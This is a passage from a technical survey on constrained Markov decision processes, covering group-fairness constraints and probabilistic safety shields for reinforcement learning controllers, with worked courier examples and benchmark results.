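| Benchmark | States | New algorithm | HyperProb | HyperPAYNT |
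|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin from 20 biased flips | 383 | under 1 s | timeout | under 1 s |
| Fair coin from 200 biased flips | 39,803 | 3 s | timeout | timeout |
| Fair coin from 500 biased flips | 249,503 | 1,358 s | out of memory | timeout |
| Robot and janitor | 994,803 | 6 s | not supported | timeout |
| Timing attack, 16-step counter | 13,039 | under 1 s | out of memory | 21 s |
| Timing attack, 28-step counter | 1,425,379 | 490 s | out of memory | timeout |

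The coin benchmarks generalise John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one, which is to flip twice, use the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. If the bias may vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from flip to flip, the probabilities of the two outcomes can differ by up to 0.042, so the algorithm rejects exact equality and confirms equality within 0.05. The timing-attack benchmarks test whether an attacker can learn something about a secret key by measuring a program's running time.

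The two older tools search only memoryless deterministic policies. This restriction doesn't change the answer for the coin and the robot, so those comparisons are direct. For the timing attacks in the table, the older tools solve a different and harder problem. The new algorithm spent nearly all of the 490 seconds building the model and less than one second solving it. The restriction can also change the answer, as on a 48-state train benchmark where one start state was at least as good as another under every memoryless deterministic policy, but not under every policy with memory. All these benchmarks come from security, robotics and randomised algorithms, so their sizes are only a rough guide to how large a group fairness problem can be solved.

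The courier must also respect the overall failure limit, so a single comparison isn't enough. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler et al., 2026) extends the method to several comparisons that must hold together under the same policies. Each comparison gets its own reward, and the method checks whether all the expected rewards can lie within their bounds at once. This is close to the earlier problem of meeting several limits, except that the rewards may be negative. The courier's requirements become $|f_A - f_B| \leq 0.02$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}f_A + \tfrac{1}{2}f_B \leq 0.1$. With more districts, there is one comparison for each pair. Cost is not a probability, so finding the lowest-cost policy that meets these requirements still requires the linear program.

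In one example, the groups are the six faces of a die that a program simulates with biased coins. The policy can set each coin's probability of showing 0 anywhere between 0.59 and 0.61. This can bring the probabilities of the faces within 0.13 of each other with one simulation method, but only within 0.15 with the older Knuth-Yao method.

The extended algorithm is still exponential only in the number of different targets, provided that no comparison requires two values to differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Such a requirement is a disjunction, because either value may be the larger, and having several such requirements makes the problem NP-complete even if all the probabilities concern the same target. Parity limits avoid this difficulty because they require values to be close together.

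### One rule for every group

All the courier's policies so far treat the districts differently, and the methods above can also produce policies that treat groups differently. Wen and colleagues include the group in the state, and Gerlach and colleagues use policies that remember their start state. Deng and colleagues compute a separate policy for each group, although they note that their technique also works with a common policy. An operator may have to use the same policy for every group. If the courier must use the short route with the same probability $p$ in both districts, the gap is $|0.14p - 0.02|$. A limit of 0.02 then requires $p \leq 2/7$, which raises the lowest expected cost from 3.11 to $34/7 \approx 4.86$.

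| Limit on the failure gap | Separate rules | One rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.89 | 3.45 |
| 0.02 | 3.11 | 4.86 |
| 0 | 3.33 | 5.43 |

A common rule is expensive here because the courier can reduce the risk in A only by also taking the long route in B, where it helps much less. The extra spending does reduce the failure probabilities. With a permitted gap of 0.02, they are about 0.071 in A and 0.051 in B under the common rule, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 under separate rules.

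A common rule can also make the computation harder. With one decision per run, the courier's problem remains linear. In a longer model, the groups may visit a state different numbers of times, and the policy must still use the same action probabilities there. If $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the counts for the two groups, this means

$$\frac{y_A(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} y_A(s,a')} = \frac{y_B(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} y_B(s,a')}$$

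for every shared state and action. Both sides are ratios that depend on the policy, so the linear program no longer applies.

Removing the group's name from the state may not enforce a common rule. If all trips to B are longer than those to A, a policy that sees the distance can still tell the districts apart, and so can a policy that remembers an earlier address. Before computing anything, the designer therefore has to decide which information the policy may use, since this choice affects both the cost of parity and the method.

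### Average, long-run and per-step fairness

A parity constraint on a whole run lets unfair treatment at one time cancel unfair treatment at another. For example, suppose both districts have A's roads and each receives a parcel every day. The table shows which schedules keep the gap in average failure probability within 0.02.

| Schedule | Every day | Average over 200 days | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
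| Long route for one district and short for the other, swapping daily | no | yes | yes |
| Long for A and short for B for 100 days, then long for both | no | no | yes |
| Short with probability 4/9 for both, every day | yes | yes | yes |

A discounted average can also hide such differences. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weighted average gap over two days of the swapping schedule is just under 0.01, although the gap on each day is 0.18. Wen and colleagues use a discounted definition, so a small gap under their definition doesn't show that the groups were treated similarly at each step.

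A long-run constraint places no limit on any finite period, however long. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment*, require the system to spend at least a given share of its time in each state. In one example, several clients share a server and pay different prices. A server that only maximises revenue would always put the highest payer first. To protect the others, the operator can set a minimum share of time for states in which a low-paying client has few jobs waiting. Ghalme and colleagues also suggest applying this to a company's workforce, where random resignations make it impossible to guarantee diversity every day.

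If $x(s,a)$ is the long-run share of steps at which the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, the requirement is

$$\sum_{a \in A(s)} x(s,a) \geq \rho_s,$$

where $\rho_s$ is the minimum share for state $s$. This is linear, so it can go straight into a linear program for long-run averages. It guarantees each group a level of service but doesn't limit the gap between groups. It may also be infeasible. If a model has two states and only one action, which leads to the second state with probability $\alpha$, then no policy can spend more than a share $\alpha$ of its time there. Ghalme and colleagues suggest adding an action that moves the system to a random state, which makes every minimum below $1/n$ feasible in a model with $n$ states. This helps only if the real system has such an action.

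Per-step fairness rules out both of the uneven schedules in the table. Deng and colleagues require equal acceptance rates at each step while the decision-maker maximises reward over the whole episode. If the state is fully visible and the groups have separate policies, per-step demographic parity remains linear, but it needs a copy of each count for every step. It can reduce reward much more than requiring parity only on average, because the policy can't make up for a gap later. Per-step parity constrains probabilities, so one district may still lose more parcels than the other by chance. A limit on the gap in every finite run is stricter.

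Parity in one outcome also doesn't guarantee parity in another. In *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) limit the gap in expected total reward between groups for several tasks at once. They tested this on a simulated river with seven positions, where two groups of swimmers face different currents. One task rewards reaching the far end and the other rewards swimming past the third position. An earlier algorithm that enforced fairness only on the first task kept the gap small there but clearly exceeded the limit on the second, even though both tasks reward swimming in the same direction. Song and colleagues' method did not significantly exceed the limit on either task, but it must start from a policy already known to be strictly fair on every task.

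## Shields that correct another controller's actions

An operator who wants to keep an existing controller, such as the app that picks the courier's route, needs a shield rather than a new policy. If the limit on the failure probability is zero, a shield can enforce it by preventing every failure, without ever changing a policy that was already safe. If the limit is strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that both enforces the limit and leaves safe policies unchanged, so the designer has to relax one of these requirements.

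### The classical shield for zero risk

The procedure for keeping every run out of the bad states also produces a shield. It deletes dangerous actions until nothing changes. What remains is the largest set $W$ of states, none of them bad, in which every state has at least one action that cannot lead outside $W$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* describes the same computation as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes, and $W$ as the set of states from which the system can always win. In state $s$ the shield allows the actions

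$$\{a \in A(s) : \delta(s,a)(s') = 0 \text{ for every } s' \notin W\}.$$

This rule checks only one step at a time, but it makes the whole run safe. The run starts in $W$, every allowed action keeps it in $W$, and every state in $W$ has an allowed action, so the system never gets stuck or reaches a bad state.

The rule also never changes the actions of a safe policy. A blocked action can lead to a state outside $W$, from which every policy fails with positive probability. A policy that ever takes a blocked action therefore has a positive failure probability, which exceeds a limit of zero.

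One example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* is a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second and in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. To reduce wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The game has 602 states and leaves out the heater's energy use, which the controller is supposed to learn.

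The shield requires only a list of possible outcomes, so a rough model is enough if it includes everything that can happen in the real system. A rougher model makes the shield block more actions. It may block an action that is harmless in the real system because the action could cause a failure in another system that fits the model.

Position and speed are continuous, so a physical system usually has infinitely many states. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into a grid and computes $W$ over its cells. It simulates the system from sample points in each cell to find the possible next cells. This sampling can miss a rare transition, and the shield may then allow a dangerous action, so Brorholt and colleagues check the finished shield with further simulations.

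### A list of actions or a replacement

A pre-shield gives a list of allowed actions to a controller that can choose from it. A post-shield replaces unsafe actions that the controller proposes, so it also works with a controller that nobody can modify.

If the controller is still learning when the shield replaces its action, the designer must choose what reward to assign to the original proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* considers either punishing the proposal or crediting it with the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the shield must stay in place after training because the controller may still propose unsafe actions. The controller can also rank several actions and let the shield carry out the highest-ranked safe one, which respects the controller's preferences better than an arbitrary replacement.

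Heck and colleagues extend both kinds of shield to controllers that choose actions at random. When a post-shield rejects a proposal, it removes the actions that raise the lowest achievable failure probability and rescales the remaining probabilities. For example, if a controller proposes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield removes the first, the other two get probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Every post-shield defines a pre-shield that lists exactly the proposals the post-shield would leave unchanged. For a randomised controller, these proposals are probability distributions over actions.

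### Threshold rules

The classical shield cannot help the courier, because both routes sometimes fail and $W$ does not contain the depot. A threshold shield instead rates each action by the lowest failure probability that is still achievable after it. If $V_{\min}(s)$ is the lowest failure probability from state $s$, which value iteration computes, the rating is

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \sum_{s' \in S} \delta(s,a)(s')\, V_{\min}(s').$$

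At the depot, the ratings are 0.2 for the short route and 0.02 for the long one. There are several ways to turn ratings into a rule:

| Rule | Allows action $a$ if | Allows the short route if |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | $1 - Q_{\min}(s,a) \geq \gamma$ | $\gamma \leq 0.8$ |
| Relative, on the probability of staying safe | $1 - Q_{\min}(s,a) \geq r\,(1 - V_{\min}(s))$ | $r \leq 0.816$ |
| Relative, on the failure probability | $r\, Q_{\min}(s,a) \leq V_{\min}(s)$ | $r \leq 0.1$ |
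| Additive | $Q_{\min}(s,a) \leq V_{\min}(s) + \kappa$ | $\kappa \geq 0.18$ |

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) introduced the third rule in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, where they called it a δ-shield and wrote δ for the factor $r$. At $r = 1$ it allows only the safest actions, and at $r = 0$ it allows everything. They chose a relative rule because in some states every action may be risky, and an absolute threshold could then block them all. A relative rule always allows the safest action, so the controller always has an action to take and the lowest achievable failure probability stays the same.

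The δ-shield has a serious drawback in states where the safest action carries no risk. The right side of its inequality is then zero, so for any positive $r$ the shield blocks every risky action, even if the risk is one in a billion. The additive rule and the relative rule on the probability of staying safe do not have this problem.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about models with estimated probabilities, but its shield also combines two of the rules. The shield first applies an absolute threshold $\gamma$ to each action's probability of staying safe for the next $h$ steps. If no action passes, it allows those whose probability is within $\kappa$ of the best. With $\gamma = 0.99$, neither of the courier's routes passes, and $\kappa = 0.05$ then allows only the long route.

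Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN and on a warehouse robot. They learned from observation how the ghosts or the other robots move, then computed the ratings on a model that contained only positions. A full model would also have to record which rewards the player has collected, which multiplies the number of states by $2^n$ when there are $n$ possible reward locations. Their safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. In both tasks, the shielded learner had fewer safety violations, performed better and needed far fewer training episodes than the unshielded one.

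### Property syntax and cost-optimal shields in Tempest

Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021), in *TEMPEST*, present a program that extends Storm and computes a shield from a one-line property. They give examples of three kinds:

```
⟨PreSafety, γ=0.9⟩    ⟨⟨shield⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ G<=14 !crash ]
⟨PostSafety, λ=0.95⟩  ⟨⟨shield⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ G<=14 !crash ]
⟨Optimal⟩             ⟨⟨shield⟩⟩ R^r min=? [ S ]
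```

`G<=14 !crash` means that no crash happens in the next 14 steps, and `Pmax=?` denotes the highest achievable probability of that. The first property produces a pre-shield that allows an action if this probability is at least 0.9 after the action. The second produces a post-shield that blocks an action if its probability is below 0.95 times that of the best action. In this syntax, `λ` is the ratio $r$ of the table, not a failure limit. The third property minimizes the long-run average of a cost $r$ per step.

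Tempest writes out a pre-shield as a list of the actions allowed in each state, with each action's probability of staying safe. It writes out a post-shield as a list of the action to carry out for each proposed action. In one state of a sample warehouse, the pre-shield allows a robot to go east, with probability 0.9 of staying safe, or west, with probability 1. The post-shield in the same example changes east to west.

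The third kind, an optimal shield, has no safety threshold. It weighs the controller's performance against an intervention cost, the price the shield pays each time it changes a decision. If the controller proposes $a$ and the shield carries out $a'$, the cost of the step could be

$$c(s,a') + w \cdot [a' \neq a],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the shield changes the action and 0 otherwise. Suppose a traffic-light controller's proposal leaves 12 cars waiting and another setting leaves 9, with no difference afterwards. An intervention cost of 2 makes the change worthwhile, since $9 + 2 < 12$, but an intervention cost of 5 does not. In the warehouse, such a shield can penalise waiting and send a robot on a detour once waiting at a blocked corridor becomes too expensive.

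A weighted sum gives the best compromise only for the chosen $w$, and another $w$ may give a different shield, although Pranger and colleagues describe the result as maximal performance with minimal interference. An optimal shield also isn't guaranteed to keep the failure probability below a given limit.

Tempest can model part of the surroundings as an opponent, so its models are games rather than MDPs. The warehouse games had between 5,184 and 186,624 states. For the traffic lights, Tempest was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier program for computing optimal shields.

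### Small risks that add up

Threshold shields do not guarantee that the whole run stays within the limit. In an example from Heck and colleagues, a system makes two decisions in a row. Each time, the risky action causes an immediate failure with probability 0.1 and the careful action does not. If the system survives both decisions, it still fails with probability 0.1, regardless of the actions chosen. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.2.

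| First decision | Second decision | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0.1 |
| risky | careful | 0.19 |
| careful | risky | 0.19 |
| risky | risky | 0.271 |

An absolute rule that requires the system to stay safe with probability at least 0.8 allows the risky action at both decisions, because the lowest failure probability achievable after taking it is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$ each time, below the limit of 0.2. But a controller that takes it twice fails with probability 0.271. With ten such decisions, the shield would still allow the risky action every time, and a controller that always took it would fail with probability $1 - 0.9^{11} \approx 0.69$.

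Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A δ-shield allows both risky actions if $r$ is at most about 0.53 and neither if $r$ is higher, but the limit permits exactly one. This happens because the rule ignores the risk already taken. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore claims only that its threshold can be met "when ignoring past risk". One remedy is to store the remaining risk in the state, as *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does.

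A δ-shield can make mistakes even at a single decision, because its rule does not depend on the limit. With a limit of 0.1 and $r = 0.5$, it allows an action with a failure probability of 0.14 if the safest alternative has 0.1. If the safest alternative has 0, it blocks an action with a failure probability of 0.1, although the limit permits it. Heck and colleagues prove that both errors can occur for every $r$ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

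To check whether a threshold shield is safe for a particular model, the designer deletes the blocked actions and computes the highest failure probability that any policy can still reach. If this probability is within the limit, the shield is safe for every controller that chooses from the remaining actions. In the example it is 0.271, which is above the limit, so the shield is unsafe.

### Why no shield can have both properties

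A shield that remembers the whole history would catch the second risky action, but even with memory, a shield can't always be both safe and fully permissive. A shield is safe if every controller meets the limit under it, and fully permissive if it leaves unchanged every policy that meets the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states for which no shield is both.

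In their model for a limit of 0.5, a coin toss sends a courier north or south. Each side has one road that always leads to delivery and one on which the parcel is always lost. The five states are the start, the two sides, *delivered* and *failed*.

| Road in the north | Road in the south | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0 |
| bad | good | 0.5 |
| good | bad | 0.5 |
| bad | bad | 1 |

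The first three policies meet the limit. We assume that some shield is safe and fully permissive, and apply it to a controller that takes the bad road on both sides.

1. In the north, the shield receives the history "start, north" and the proposal "bad road". It would receive exactly the same information from the second policy in the table, which is safe. A fully permissive shield must leave that policy unchanged, so it must let the bad road through.
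2. In the south, the third policy leads to the same conclusion, so the shield must let the bad road through there as well.
3. The controller therefore takes the bad road on both sides and fails with probability 1, so the shield isn't safe. This contradicts the assumption.

For any other limit $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, we can add direct routes to delivery and failure. Let $x$ be the smaller of $\lambda/2$ and $(1-\lambda)/2$. The start leads to each side with probability $x$, straight to failure with probability $\lambda - x$, and straight to delivery with probability $1 - \lambda - x$. A policy with one bad road then fails with probability exactly $\lambda$, which is allowed, while a policy with two fails with probability $\lambda + x$. For a limit of 0.1, these failure probabilities are 0.1 and 0.15. The three steps of the proof still apply.

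The proof covers shields that remember the full history and shields that choose at random. It relies on the fact that a shield observes only one run, while the failure probability also depends on what the controller would have done in other runs. A shield with access to the controller's whole policy could compute the failure probability and intervene only when it was too high. The difficulty disappears when the limit is zero, because a single possible failing run then exceeds it.

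Some models do have a shield with both properties. The original courier makes only one decision, so the probability $p$ of taking the short route determines its whole policy. With a failure limit of 0.1, a shield that receives $p$ can leave it unchanged up to 4/9 and choose the long route when it is higher. The app must report $p$, because a shield that receives only the route drawn that morning cannot distinguish a harmless controller from a dangerous one.

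### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues propose two shields that each fully satisfy one property. Both keep a running total over the current run and make an assumption about how the controller behaves in all other situations. The optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behavior, and the pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous.

The optimistic shield adds up the incurred risk, the amount by which the decisions so far have raised the failure probability above the lowest possible value. If $d_k$ is the choice at step $k$, which may be random, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to that step, then

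$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big).$$

The shield allows a proposal as long as this sum, including the proposal, is at most $\lambda - V_{\min}(s_0)$. After that it allows only the safest actions. The factor $\Pr(h_k)$ is there because a dangerous decision matters less if few runs reach it.

The pessimistic shield adds up the incurred safety, the amount by which the decisions have lowered the failure probability below the highest possible value. $V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the counterparts of $V_{\min}$ and $Q_{\min}$ for the most dangerous behaviour:

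$$\text{incurred safety} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k,d_k)\big).$$

It allows a proposal only if this sum is at least $V_{\max}(s_0) - \lambda$. Until then it insists on the safest actions.

Take the example with two decisions and a limit of 0.2, and suppose that the controller tosses a fair coin between the risky and the careful action at the first decision. For the optimistic shield,

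$$\text{incurred risk} = (0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 0.1) - 0.1 = 0.045.$$

The margin is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, so it allows the coin toss. For the pessimistic shield,

$$\text{incurred safety} = 0.271 - (0.5 \times 0.271 + 0.5 \times 0.19) = 0.0405.$$

It requires $0.271 - 0.2 = 0.071$, so it blocks the coin toss. The two answers differ because the controller has not yet made the second decision. Its failure probability will be 0.145 if it is careful then and 0.2305 if it takes the risk.

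Both shields make mistakes in this example. The optimistic shield allows a controller that tosses the coin and then always takes the risk, because its incurred risk does not exceed 0.09 in any run, but its failure probability of 0.2305 exceeds the limit. The pessimistic shield changes a controller that takes the risk first and is careful afterwards, although this controller's failure probability of 0.19 is within the limit.

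The optimistic shield is fully permissive because the risk a policy incurs in a single run is at most its total excess risk, $f - V_{\min}(s_0)$, where $f$ is the policy's failure probability. A policy with $f \leq \lambda$ therefore always stays within the margin. By the same reasoning, the incurred safety is at most $V_{\max}(s_0) - f$. If it reaches $V_{\max}(s_0) - \lambda$, then $f$ is at most $\lambda$ whatever the controller does later, so the pessimistic shield is safe.

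Each shield has only a weak version of the other property. The optimistic shield guarantees that the decisions in any single run are consistent with some safe policy. For example, suppose a parcel goes to one of ten districts with equal probability, each district has a good and a bad road, and the risk limit is 0.1. The bad road in any one district has an incurred risk of exactly 0.1, so the shield allows it in all ten, and a controller that always takes it fails with probability 1. The pessimistic shield guarantees that it changes a decision only if the decisions so far are also consistent with some unsafe policy, a condition that most policies meet early in a run.

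### Shields from recorded decisions

A safe shield for the courier with two sides could allow the bad road in the north with probability up to $p$ and the one in the south with probability up to $1-p$. The worst controller then fails with probability $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$, exactly the limit. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. Every $p$ between 0 and 1 gives a different saturated shield, and none is more permissive than another.

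Saturated shields exist for every MDP, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and doesn't provide a way to compute one. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields step by step from decisions the controller has made, such as those in a log file. Each record consists of a history and the choice the controller proposed after it.

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next record and provisionally allow its choice, along with the earlier choices in its history.
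3. Compute the highest failure probability of any controller under the new shield.
4. Keep the addition if this is within the limit, and otherwise discard it. Then return to step 2.

Step 3 works backwards from the longest histories. The value of a history $h$ that ends in state $s$ is

$$V(h) = \max\Big(\{V_{\min}(s)\} \cup \{Q(h,d) : d \text{ is allowed after } h\}\Big),$$

where $Q(h,d)$ is the average value of the histories that can follow. If the log contains the bad road in the north and then the bad road in the south, the first addition raises the value at the start to 0.5 and stays. The second would raise it to 1, so the method discards it.

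The result agrees with some saturated shield on all the recorded decisions, but which shield depends on the order of the log. If unimportant risky decisions come first, they can use up the limit and leave no room for useful ones. The method's weakness is that it ignores how much a decision is worth to the controller. Heck and colleagues suggest first using another shield to filter out some of the early records.

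The offline version uses a complete log. The online version starts without data, shields one episode (one run of the task), then adds that episode's records to its data and computes a new shield for the next episode. It therefore blocks a risky decision the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. The limit on the probability of failure applies to each episode separately, so with a limit of 0.1, the chance of at least one failure in 20 episodes can be as high as 0.88.

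Updating the shield at every step is unsafe, although it would let an acceptable decision go through immediately. Suppose the shield has no records yet and the controller always proposes the bad road. Whether the coin sends the courier north or south, the shield adds the bad road on that side, computes a worst-case failure probability of 0.5 and allows it. The parcel is always lost, so the actual failure probability is 1. Each of the two possible shields is safe on its own, but the coin toss decides which one applies. Updating only between episodes avoids this because the shield is then fixed before the coin toss.

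A memoryless shield applies the same method to states instead of histories. One record then covers every visit to a state, so the shield needs less data and storage. But it can't restrict risky actions to runs that started carefully. In the example with two decisions, it has to treat the second the same way whatever the first was.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models. *Corridor* (15 states) is a slippery grid with a pit. *Power manager* (797 states) serves incoming requests until its battery runs out. *Drone* (1,859 states) and *large drone* (about 87,000 states) are delivery tasks with obstacles and a zone where drones can collide. Each model had three controllers: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one whose training rewards favoured safe choices, and one that chose at random. The limits were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the corridor and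 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 for the others.

Where possible, they computed the failure probability exactly from the Markov chain induced by the controller and shield together, as they did for the classical, threshold, offline and memoryless shields. They simulated the optimistic shield because it would have required a separate state for nearly every history until the risk margin ran out, and the online shield because it keeps changing. They also simulated the pessimistic shield. They averaged three simulations, each with a million steps in episodes of at most 50 steps.

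The table shows some of the results. Each entry gives the failure probability with the shield, followed by the share of decisions that the shield allowed.

| Model and controller | Without shield | Limit | Classical | Additive threshold | Optimistic | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.101; 21% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% | 0; 2% |
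| Corridor, random | 0.733 | 0.2 | 0; 12% | 0; 12% | 0.729; 100% | 0.199; 19% | 0.200; 22% | 0; 12% |
| Power manager, greedy | 0.479 | 0.05 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.161; 100% | 0.047; 84% | 0.050; 85% | 0.044; 84% |
| Power manager, random | 0.131 | 0.2 | 0; 80% | 0.131; 100% | 0.029; 100% | 0.005; 83% | 0.006; 84% | 0.131; 100% |
| Drone, greedy | 0.240 | 0.2 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.242; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% | 0.054; 24% |
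| Drone, random | 0.962 | 0.2 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0.269; 100% | 0.000; 72% | 0.000; 72% | 0.027; 81% |
| Large drone, greedy | 0.912 | 0.2 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.586; 97% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% | 0; 16% |

The offline shield often reaches the limit, and it allows far more of a greedy controller's decisions than the classical shield does. The online shield nearly matches the offline shield without any data collected in advance. The pessimistic shield allows almost exactly the same share of decisions as the classical shield in every case. The δ-shield does too, because every model has a policy with no risk.

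The additive threshold shield often behaved like the classical shield or as if there were no shield. When it stays within the limit, it can be the better choice. For example, with the greedy controller on the large drone model, it allowed 92 per cent of decisions, compared with 74 per cent for the offline shield. But the designer can find out whether it stays within the limit only by checking it on the model.

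The offline shield learned nothing useful from the random controller on the drone model, probably because random histories of up to 50 steps hardly ever repeat, so recorded histories are little help in predicting new ones. The memoryless shield, which ignores the history, allowed more actions on that model. On the corridor, it was no better than the classical shield in most cases.

On the drone model, the optimistic shield allowed every decision of the random controller, so it should not have changed the failure probability. But the simulation gave 0.269, compared with 0.962 without a shield, probably because the simulated episodes end after 50 steps and miss later failures. The simulated figures for the online shield may be too low for the same reason, although its guarantee is proved and doesn't depend on them. Simulated figures also vary by chance, and the optimistic shield's 0.101 on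 the corridor is too close to 0.1 to show a violation.

All the shields were fast enough for many uses. The table shows decisions per second and additional memory in megabytes, both measured with the greedy controller and a limit of 0.2. The decision rates include the time spent simulating the system.

| Model | Classical | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2,700; 5 MB | 1,800; 72 MB | 2,100; 40 MB | 1,800; 42 MB |
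| Power manager | 2,900; 1 MB | 1,600; 362 MB | 2,300; 391 MB | 2,500; 27 MB |
| Drone | 2,700; 2 MB | 700; 432 MB | 1,600; 229 MB | 1,200; 194 MB |
| Large drone | 2,200; 11 MB | 900; 99 MB | 1,800; 126 MB | 1,600; 117 MB |

The optimistic and pessimistic shields handled between 1,500 and 2,600 decisions per second, since they only keep a running total. In most cases, the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps. Long episodes are the main thing that slows the online shield, because every recorded history grows with them. On the drone model, it handled 2,200 decisions per second with episodes of 10 steps but only 300 with episodes of 200.

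## Shields that carry the remaining risk or cost budget

The shields that learn from recorded decisions block a risky choice until it has appeared in the data. If a controller can specify in advance how much risk it will take after each possible outcome, a shield can check these amounts immediately, without records. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall designed such a shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield extends the state with a risk budget $q$, the highest failure probability allowed from that point on.

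### Dividing the budget

A run starts with the budget $q = \lambda$, the limit on the failure probability. In state $s$, the controller submits a probability $v(a)$ for every action and a budget $\alpha(s')$ for every possible next state. The shield permits the submission if

$$\sum_{a \in A(s)} v(a) \sum_{s' \in S} \delta(s,a)(s')\, \alpha(s') \leq q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(s') \geq \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

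The first condition keeps the average budget at the next step within the current one. In the second, $\beta(s')$ is a close upper bound on the lowest failure probability from $s'$, so the controller can't assign a budget that no policy could meet. Bad states have $\beta = 1$, so an immediate failure with probability 0.1 uses up 0.1 of the budget.

To apply this to the courier, we add a state for each road. The failure probability is 0.2 on the short road and 0.02 on the long one, so these are the smallest budgets that the roads can have. With a budget of 0.1 at the depot, the courier can't simply take the short road, but a lottery fits the budget exactly:

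$$\tfrac{4}{9} \times 0.2 + \tfrac{5}{9} \times 0.02 = 0.1.$$

The linear program found this same policy, which has an expected cost of 4.22. The budget doubles if the lottery picks the short road and falls to a fifth if it picks the long one. A budget can rise in one run as long as it falls enough in others.

When the next budgets are fixed, the permitted action probabilities form a region, and each of its corners mixes at most two actions. The shield offers only these corners. In the courier example, they are the long road and the 4/9 lottery. A controller can produce any other permitted mixture by choosing among the corners at random.

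Budgets also solve the example with two decisions, where the limit was 0.2 and a threshold shield allowed a failure probability of 0.271. A controller that takes the risky action first uses 0.1 of its budget on the chance of immediate failure, which leaves surviving runs a budget of at most $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.111$. At the second decision, the risky action requires a budget of 0.19 and the careful one requires 0.1, so the shield permits the risky action with a probability of only about 0.12. A controller that takes the careful action first still has the full 0.2 and may take the risky action at the second decision.

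### Why the limit holds

Let $f_n(s,q)$ be the probability that a run from state $s$ with budget $q$ fails within $n$ steps. For $n = 0$, this probability is 1 in a bad state, where the budget is also 1, and 0 in every other state, so it never exceeds $q$. Suppose $f_n$ never exceeds the budget. The probability of failing within $n+1$ steps is the average of $f_n$ over the next states. This is at most the average of their budgets, which is at most $q$ by the first condition. A run that starts with budget $\lambda$ therefore fails with probability at most $\lambda$, however long it lasts.

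The proof doesn't depend on how well the controller has learned its task, so the limit also holds in every training episode. Failures can still happen during training, because the limit applies to each episode separately.

The bound $\beta$ must also guarantee that the controller always has a permitted choice. It does so if the safest action, with the smallest next budgets, always fits:

$$\min_{a \in A(s)} \sum_{s' \in S} \delta(s,a)(s')\, \beta(s') \leq \beta(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ that is not bad.}$$

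Ordinary value iteration approaches the true failure probabilities from below, which would make the shield unsafe. If it gave the long road a failure probability of 0.01 instead of 0.02, the courier could take the short road with probability 0.474 and would fail with probability 0.105. Overestimating it as 0.03 is safe, but lowers the probability of taking the short road to 0.412 and raises the expected cost to 4.35. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall therefore use interval iteration, whose upper sequence bounds the true probabilities from above.

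### What the shield needs to know

The shield requires a finite model that includes the probabilities that affect failure. Rewards and anything else that doesn't affect safety can be unknown. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. The paper proves this for discounted rewards, which include discounted costs as negative rewards. This holds because any safe policy can use its probability of failure from each next state as that state's budget. These budgets satisfy both conditions, so the shield excludes no safe policy.

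The best policy in the enlarged model can be memoryless and deterministic. In the original model, the same policy may still need memory to track the budget. It may also need randomisation, because a lottery such as the courier's is a single choice in the enlarged model.

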